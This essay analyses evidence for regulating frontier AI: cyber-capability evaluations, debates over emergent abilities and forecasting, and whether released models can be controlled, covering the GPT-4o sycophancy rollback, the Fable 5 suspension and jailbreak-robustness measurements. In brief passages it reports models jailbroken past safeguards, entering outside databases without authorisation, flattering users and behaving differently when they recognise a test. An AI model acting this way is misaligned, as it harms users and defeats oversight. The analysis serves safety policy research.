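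In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover by a model. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

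Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version's result on AISI's other range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, is better evidence of improvement. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

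AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders or trying to remove them, and much of the usual defensive software is missing. The model is also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can keep trying approaches that would be detected elsewhere. In a well-defended company, the first alarm might end the attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that its ranges still lacked these defences. It had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

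The same tests may also understate what an attacker willing to spend more than AISI did could achieve. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further when they had more computing power, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit.

Taking over one small network is a serious crime, but it does far less harm than the disruption of key societal functions that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. To cause that much harm, an attacker would have to break into many networks at once or into a few that society depends on, such as those that run a power grid. A model makes an attack on many networks more plausible because the attacker can run many copies of it. To break into the networks society depends on, the model would have to defeat strong defences.

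### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI has tested its models against better-protected software. It grades them under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the level above "High". In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In July, it treated three more models as High in both cybersecurity and biology in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

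A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. "Hardened" means deliberately made difficult to attack.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers may have been in Astra's training data, the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. The published test results reflect the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, which differs from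 what ordinary customers get.

This is stronger evidence of danger than AISI's simulated ranges provide, because the software was real and well protected. It still does not fully demonstrate what the definition requires, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not explain how much the experts guided the model. The company may have withheld further evidence, since a detailed account of new attacks would itself be dangerous.

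OpenAI designated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, as Critical in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the outside security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including a popular mobile operating system. However, no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. These results are consistent with the designation, because a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical without being able to defeat every defence.

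Defenders can also use the models' cyber capabilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on who gets a model first and how quickly people install security updates. A hospital that runs an old version of Firefox is not protected by fixes in a newer one. This makes the net harm from cyber capabilities harder to estimate than the capabilities themselves.

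### What a precautionary designation proves

Developers' announcements can sound alike but mean different things. A company that treats a model as High, or says it cannot rule out a capability, is reporting that its tests were not reassuring enough, whereas a company that concludes a model meets a threshold is claiming that the capability exists.

| Date | Model | Designation | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
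| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Uplift towards biological weapons not ruled out | Precaution |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Treated as High in cybersecurity and biology | Precaution |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1, but not CB-2 | Precaution for known weapons |
| August 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity | Finding |
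| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Meet Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology | Finding |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out serious uplift from the model, according to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was then among the models that Hong and colleagues gave to the novices in their trial, with the filters off, and they found no significant increase in the number who finished. This does not prove the precaution wrong, because the trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect and the safeguards were meant to cover worse cases than an average student. But it does show why a decision to add stricter safeguards is not evidence that a model has made an attack more likely.

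A designation shows that the developer took the possibility of severe harm seriously enough to accept some drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Infobae reports that the company's tighter restrictions make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A company that only wanted publicity would have had easier ways to get it. Accepting these drawbacks does not show that the company set its threshold in the right place, though. Each company also writes its own threshold, so OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are not interchangeable, and a regulator cannot compare two models by their labels alone.

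Good evidence now supports the weak form of the claim for cyberattacks, which is that recent models could plausibly give substantial help to someone attempting serious damage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also cites incidents in which models exploited unknown flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation. The same claim is plausible but unproven for biology, because the only large laboratory trial used models that developers have since replaced, and the newer tests do not measure what novices can do.

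The existing evidence is enough to justify requiring tests and disclosure, which would also produce the evidence that is missing. It is a weaker basis for restricting a particular model over its biological capabilities. *Trust but Verify* recommends that governments check companies' claims about risk instead of relying on them. Those checks would be more informative if developers had to state, before testing a model, which results would lead them to treat it as dangerous.

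## Whether dangerous capabilities appear without warning

Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them. Defenders and critics of that argument often conflate three claims: that abilities jump, so that a larger model easily does what a smaller one could hardly do at all; that progress surprises forecasters; and that tests miss abilities a model already has. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a developer may correctly predict when a jump will happen, yet be surprised by a gradual improvement it never measured.

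Nearly all the evidence comes from arithmetic, exam questions and puzzles, because researchers can study these openly. Applying it to biological weapons or cyberattacks assumes that dangerous abilities develop much as harmless ones do. That assumption is unproven but reasonable, since both draw on ordinary skills such as programming and troubleshooting.

### Abilities that seem to jump

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises steeply beyond a certain size. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples.

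A survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The models' average error at predicting text, known as loss, fell smoothly as they grew, so a developer who watched only the loss would have had no sign that arithmetic was about to improve so much. But the largest model was more than 13 times the size of the next one, so these three results cannot show whether the ability appeared at one particular size or improved steadily between the two.

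Anderljung and colleagues relied on findings of this kind in 2023. They wrote that overall performance tends to improve smoothly, but that specific abilities, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can improve quite suddenly. They also acknowledged that other researchers disputed the finding.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The main challenge came from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argued that many jumps come from how researchers mark answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the marker gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^20.

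| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | about 12% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | about 67% |

From the top row to the bottom, the model's accuracy on single tokens improves by less than a quarter, but its score under strict marking rises nearly sixtyfold. Nothing sudden has happened inside the model, and anyone who knew how its single-token accuracy was improving could have calculated the strict score in advance.

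Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The model in the top row has a 56% chance of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test, which would make the ability appear absent. On a 5,000-question test, it would get about 58 right. Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in the GPT-3 family of models. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the curves became much smoother, and when they added questions, the smaller models turned out to be better than chance. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks through their choice of measure.

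According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, who support the idea of emergence, had already found that the loss generally improved smoothly even on tasks where accuracy jumped under strict scoring. But performance on some tasks, including French-to-English translation and modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock), still jumped sharply when the scoring gave partial credit. The scoring rule therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all.

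### Why all-or-nothing success still matters

Anderljung and colleagues replied to Schaeffer in an appendix to their paper that strict scores are often the ones that matter. People care how often a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a mathematics problem is exactly right. Harm can also depend on exact success, since attack code with one wrong instruction may do nothing and a laboratory procedure with one missing step may produce no virus. A gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore abruptly change what people can do with a model, even if "emergence" poorly describes what happened inside it.

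The argument is weaker when an attacker can try again. If the models in the table each had ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one fully correct answer would be about 11% for the first, 73% for the second and almost 100% for the third. The danger would then appear earlier and more gradually. But repeated attempts help only someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is usually easier with software than with a virus.

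Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that smooth measures would help forecasters much, because a forecaster has to choose the right one beforehand. A wrong answer to a sum might count as nearly right because it is numerically close, or because it contains only one mistaken operation, and the two choices lead to different forecasts. Berti and colleagues give the example of adding 4,237 and 5,487, which makes 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is out by 7,000 but has only one digit wrong, so it does well on the measure Schaeffer and colleagues used, which counts the corrections an answer needs.

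Some of the dispute is about the definition of "emergent". In one analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if the total gain across a series of models was more than 100 times the median gain from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues object that this is too strict. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total gain of 85 points and a median gain of 10, a ratio of only 8.5, yet most people would call the last step a jump. A regulator does not need to settle the definition, because safety depends on whether an ability can go from harmless to dangerous between one assessment and the next. That could happen with a ratio of 8.5.

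### Jumps that survive smooth scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

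To test whether strict marking had caused this, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which measures how far all its stated probabilities were from the truth. Both improved markedly once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score is weaker evidence because it was already improving before that point, although Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement does not always mean the model is getting better at the task.

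This result is partly encouraging, because developers can forecast loss fairly well. A developer who knew the threshold for a dangerous ability could estimate whether a planned model would cross it. But nobody can know where a threshold is until some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all 28 stayed close to guessing on the four harder sets. A researcher who had only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it directly.

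Luck may explain some of the jumps. Training begins from random weights and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained tiny language models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. However, researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they will see a jump if one model lands in the failing cluster and the next larger one lands in the successful cluster.

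The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found a similar pattern in real language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, after randomly resetting the last part of each network and retraining it with 80 seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some of the smaller models could not produce a valid multiple-choice answer, while others reached the level of guessing or better. All the larger models reached roughly the level of guessing. The result is modest because it mostly shows whether a model had relearned the exam format.

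If much larger models behave the same way, a trial run that doesn't produce the ability is less reassuring than it seems, because the same design might have acquired it with another seed. A developer could check by training many copies, but frontier models cost too much to train that many times.

In a much broader comparison, summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. They examined 1,186 models on six of the tests and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. This result is compatible with findings of sudden jumps, because models from different developers may jump at different sizes. An average over thousands of models would hide those jumps, just as the average height of a school class rises smoothly although each child has growth spurts.

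Some jumps come from the scoring rule, and others appear to be real. But the experiments that best support real jumps used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the work on seeds used models of at most 1.5 billion. They show what can happen as a neural network learns, but not how often it happens in a frontier model.

### Attempts to forecast an ability before it appears

A sudden jump in capability would be much less worrying if developers could predict it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, a simple ability to recognise a sequence that appeared earlier and continue it in the same way. Earlier research had found that induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds, and found that this component formed a median of 975 steps before the ability did,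 about 15% of the training time up to that point. A warning based on the loss came only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had almost begun.

Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to models that had not been used to fit it. The rule gave a correct range of dates for all 10 models with a wider network and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language. It failed on a language that Howe designed to defeat it. In that language, the component was useful for other reasons, so it formed in all 10 models that could never develop induction, and the rule gave a false alarm for each of them. Combining the component with early traces of the behaviour itself removed these false alarms.

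This is a careful demonstration on very small models. Howe found that the component also came before the ability in public models of up to 1 billion parameters, but each developer had published too few comparable training runs to test the forecasts properly. Howe describes use at the frontier as "not established". The main obstacle is that nobody knows what comes before most of the abilities that worry regulators, though researchers happen to know this for induction.

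*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast a model's performance without knowledge of its internal components. The method measures how well the model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the previous ones, so these measures can improve while the test score stays at zero. Forecasts of accuracy later in training, made from early results across an 18-fold range of compute, had about half the error of other methods. The same measures also ranked 18 finished models, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, much more accurately than loss did.

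This seems more practical for a frontier developer, but it requires a set of expert solutions. For a dangerous task, those solutions would be instructions that nobody should write down, so developers would probably have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Patel and colleagues also cite Lourie and colleagues, who found that only a minority of the scaling laws fitted to particular tasks extrapolate reliably.

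Other researchers have tried to forecast the best result a developer could achieve with a given amount of training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six tests, fitted a curve that 98% of models were expected to score below. They then checked whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On four tests, the share of newer models below the curve was less than 2 percentage points away from the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

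Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise any of the curves. They also tested the curves only on models within the same range of compute, to avoid extrapolating beyond their data. Their success therefore shows that forecasts can hold for newer models trained with familiar amounts of compute, but a regulator of frontier models would most want forecasts for models trained with more compute than any before.

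### Steady averages and failed forecasts

Average measures of AI progress can rise predictably for a while, but their pace can also change. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167 in September 2026. This is a rise of about 16 points a year, so extending the trend of 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since 2024 would have given a good forecast. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the trend in early 2024 would soon have been too low.

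Forecasts of particular abilities have done worse. In 2026, new models exceeded the trend AISI had measured in its cyber tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had already cited several forecasts that underestimated progress, including predictions of how soon models would do well on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

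The contrast between averages and particular abilities is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which makes the results comparable. The Epoch index rose at roughly its usual rate over this period. A forecaster with only the March result would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from, although the rapid rise does not by itself show that forecasts failed, since some people may have expected it.

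Average performance across many tests improves steadily partly because sudden gains on some tests coincide with slow progress on others. But a dangerous capability may depend on just a few skills, so a regulator who knew next year's average exactly would still not know whether a model could break into a well-defended computer system.

These examples don't show how often forecasts fail, because people are more likely to remember a spectacular failure than a routine success. Most of the forecasters worked from public information, while a developer knows much more about its next model, including the planned compute and training method. As Zhang and colleagues note, the GPT-4 technical report already described predicting test results from smaller training runs as an engineering goal. Developers may therefore be less surprised than outsiders, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the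 developers' forecasts.

A forecast can also predict the right ability but get the date wrong. An expert who expected strong cyber capabilities in 2028 was right about the direction of progress, but a company that planned its security around that date would have been unprepared in 2026.

### Abilities that tests miss

Tests often do not reliably show what a finished model can do, so a developer cannot safely use them in place of a forecast. The results depend on elicitation, and people keep finding better ways to elicit abilities from the same model. An early example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to reason step by step. This greatly improved performance on some problems without any change to the model, so earlier tests had understated what it could do.

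The way a model is prompted can make an ability seem absent. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues that tested four older model families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. Wei and colleagues found that some techniques, such as having a model write out its intermediate steps, brought substantial gains only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A developer who tried such a technique on a small model and saw no benefit could wrongly conclude that it would not help a large one.

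Tools have a similar effect. Anderljung and colleagues compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available. Early language models were poor at arithmetic, for example, but a model that can use a calculator does not need to be good at it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied after initial training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding, and estimated how much training compute would have produced the same improvement. They estimated that it would have taken more than five times as much compute to match most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much to match some. The techniques cost little compared with the original training.

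These figures describe the models of 2023 and earlier. Developers now build many of the same techniques into their models, so testers start from a higher level and some of the easy gains are gone. But the software used in a test can still change the score a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A tester with only the first result would have thought the model failed more than a third of the test, when it could do nearly all of it.

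Tests can also be too easy. Once every leading model answers nearly everything correctly, the test is called saturated, and its scores can no longer be used to tell which model is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, instead compares how models reach their correct answers. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts, which are full records of a model's work on a question, and used the comparisons to predict performance on harder questions. For 16 recent models, these predictions had about a fifth of the error of predictions based only on the saturated scores.

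The method was much less reliable when the researchers applied it to earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods. When they calibrated it on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had trained to work through problems at length before answering. Zhang and colleagues identified the same weakness in their curves. A method fitted to one generation of models can fail when developers change how they train the next, which is when a warning would be most useful.

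Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so even skilled testers may not see everything a model can do.

People can also discover missed abilities long after a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who found, years after OpenAI first made GPT-3 available, that the string of letters "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The fault was harmless, but it shows that a model can have millions of users and still contain something its developer doesn't know about. A foundation model can attempt so many tasks that no developer could test them all.

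### Which of the claims the case needs

The case for overseeing frontier models does not depend on sudden jumps in ability. Even if every ability improved smoothly, a developer would still have to know how capable its next model would be, and its testers could still fail to elicit everything the finished model could do. If jumps were common but always came with a clear warning, a regulator could wait for the warning. Critics therefore don't refute the case by showing that a jump results from how a test is scored, and supporters who rely on emergence are using the most disputed evidence for it.

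Jumps matter more for deciding how often to test. If abilities improve smoothly, a developer can test a model, leave a margin for error and release a slightly better version without repeating every test. If abilities jump, results from one model offer little reassurance about the next, so each model needs its own assessment. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might avoid large increases in capability between generations, which is sensible on either view because smaller steps make unpleasant surprises less likely.

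The case for separate regulation depends on capability forecasts being too unreliable to replace tests, and the public evidence suggests they are. The most precise forecasting method works for one simple ability in tiny models, broader methods are less reliable when training recipes change, and forecasts of particular abilities have repeatedly been too low.

The case for regulation also depends on tests that can find dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities before releasing it, which counts against the claim that no test can reveal a dangerous capability in time. But this is only one example, and cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because a tester can run an attack on a computer and see whether it works.

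The evidence on elicitation best supports the weaker claim that developers sometimes miss abilities that more thorough work would reveal. It also limits how long a regulator can rely on a reassuring result. If later techniques can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a model that falls just short of a dangerous threshold when tested may cross it within months. The developer would then need to apply safeguards well before the model's test scores reach the threshold, and retest the model when better techniques appear.

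## Whether a released model can be controlled or withdrawn

Tests miss some of what a model can do, so it matters a great deal whether the developer can correct a mistake after release. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that developers could do this reliably. They argued that safeguards would have to cover dangers nobody had identified yet, and that the same request can be innocent or harmful depending on who makes it. For example, a company and a propagandist might ask for the same piece of writing.

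Since 2023, the record on controlling and withdrawing released models has been better than feared for hosted models and about as bad as feared for open-weight ones. Models have also caused harm while people were testing them, which is unrelated to release.

### What the developer controls at each stage

Developers usually first use a new model internally, where staff test it and may also have it write code or run experiments. They may then give selected customers limited access, and later open the model to everyone through their own servers. Some developers publish the weights. The table shows what a developer can do at each stage if it discovers a problem.

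| Stage | What the developer can still do | What it can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Monitor all use, retrain the model, cut its internet access, delete it | Theft of the weights; anything the model has done to outside systems |
| Limited access | Vet and monitor each customer, patch the model, end a customer's access | What customers have already learned or made; leaks, if customers hold the weights |
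| General hosted access | Monitor traffic, add filters, ban accounts, restore an earlier version, withdraw the model | Harm already done with the model's answers; answers that others have saved |
| Open weights | Publish a safer version, change the licence, ask hosting sites to remove copies | The release itself, because existing copies keep working |

Monitoring a hundred million customers is harder than monitoring a hundred, but the developer still runs every copy of the model. It loses that control only when the weights leave its servers, which can happen even when it restricts who may have them. Meta announced a language model called LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

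Governments now sometimes influence which stage of release a model reaches. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that in mid-2026 the US government decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### How OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This worried OpenAI partly because many users were asking for deeply personal advice.

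OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI made the decision itself. Users lost the update's intended improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data, but little else, since the old version did much the same job.

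OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The reversal was quick partly because the fault was easy to see. Millions of people had conversations in which the model flattered them, and many could recognise it. OpenAI also had a satisfactory older version to go back to. The case is good evidence that a developer can correct a hosted model within days of noticing a fault, but a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for much longer. An ability to help with a pathogen, for example, would appear in very few conversations, and someone who wanted to use it would have no reason to report it.

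### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

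The Department of Commerce issued the order under its export-control powers, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

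Anthropic thought the reaction was excessive. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had a strong commercial interest in getting the model back. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

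The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts a 19-day suspension, although customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June.

Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so customers could keep working with a less capable one. Because Fable 5 was only three days old, few businesses could have come to depend on it. For the first week after it returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to pay with credits. Anthropic had also added a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it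 blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Switching the model off was easy, and Anthropic began doing so on the day it received the order. The company and the government then took nearly three weeks to decide whether and how to switch it back on. Withdrawal would have been much more disruptive a year later, once hospitals or banks had built the model into their work. A government might then hesitate to order a withdrawal, even if it was technically simple, which is a reason to resolve serious doubts before a model becomes widely used.

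The dispute was partly about how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), since there was no agreed method. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first measure matters most and limits the overall rating. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique that led to the suspension would score at or near zero on that measure.

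The scale could make future decisions more consistent. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the companies would be defining how serious their own failures are. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the draft before then.

### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

Neither of these remedies would have worked for an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic could act because every request passed through servers that they or their partners ran. The developer of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version or change the licence, but users can ignore both, and those with harmful aims will.

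Taking a model down achieves little when others can rebuild it, as an early case shows. In March 2023, Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600, using LLaMA and answers from an OpenAI model. They soon took it offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the code and documentation remained available. Anyone able to follow the documentation could therefore still build a copy.

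Developers can try to make the weights less dangerous before they publish them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. AISI is unsure how precise or effective this is in practice. Developers also have to filter the data before they release the weights, so filtering cannot correct a danger discovered afterwards.

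The inability to recall a model also protects its users. Fable 5's customers lost the model overnight because of an order that had nothing to do with most of them. A clinic in Kenya that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it regardless of decisions made in Washington. This substantial benefit has the same cause as the danger, so a rule cannot remove the danger without also removing the benefit.

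### Whether safeguards have become stronger

AISI regularly tries to defeat companies' safeguards, with their cooperation. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AISI has found one for every system it has tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. This strongly supports the claim that determined experts can sometimes get past a model's protections.

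Jailbreaking leading models has become much harder. AISI compared two models released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The improvement followed extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring of conversations.

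AISI found much less progress for other kinds of harmful request and for some companies' models. It also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resist attack. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter far more. This is useful to a regulator because it means that companies with weaker defences could improve them with existing methods.

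Later results fit this pattern. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

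A well-funded criminal group could afford $14,000, so even the best result does not make a model secure. But the difference matters for the much larger number of people who would give up after spending a few hundred dollars. An attacker can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so one company's good safeguards do little if a competitor's model can give the same help. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

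Stronger safeguards can also block more harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one. Anthropic deliberately accepted many such errors with Fable 5, because a wide safety margin makes a small failure less likely to let something dangerous through.

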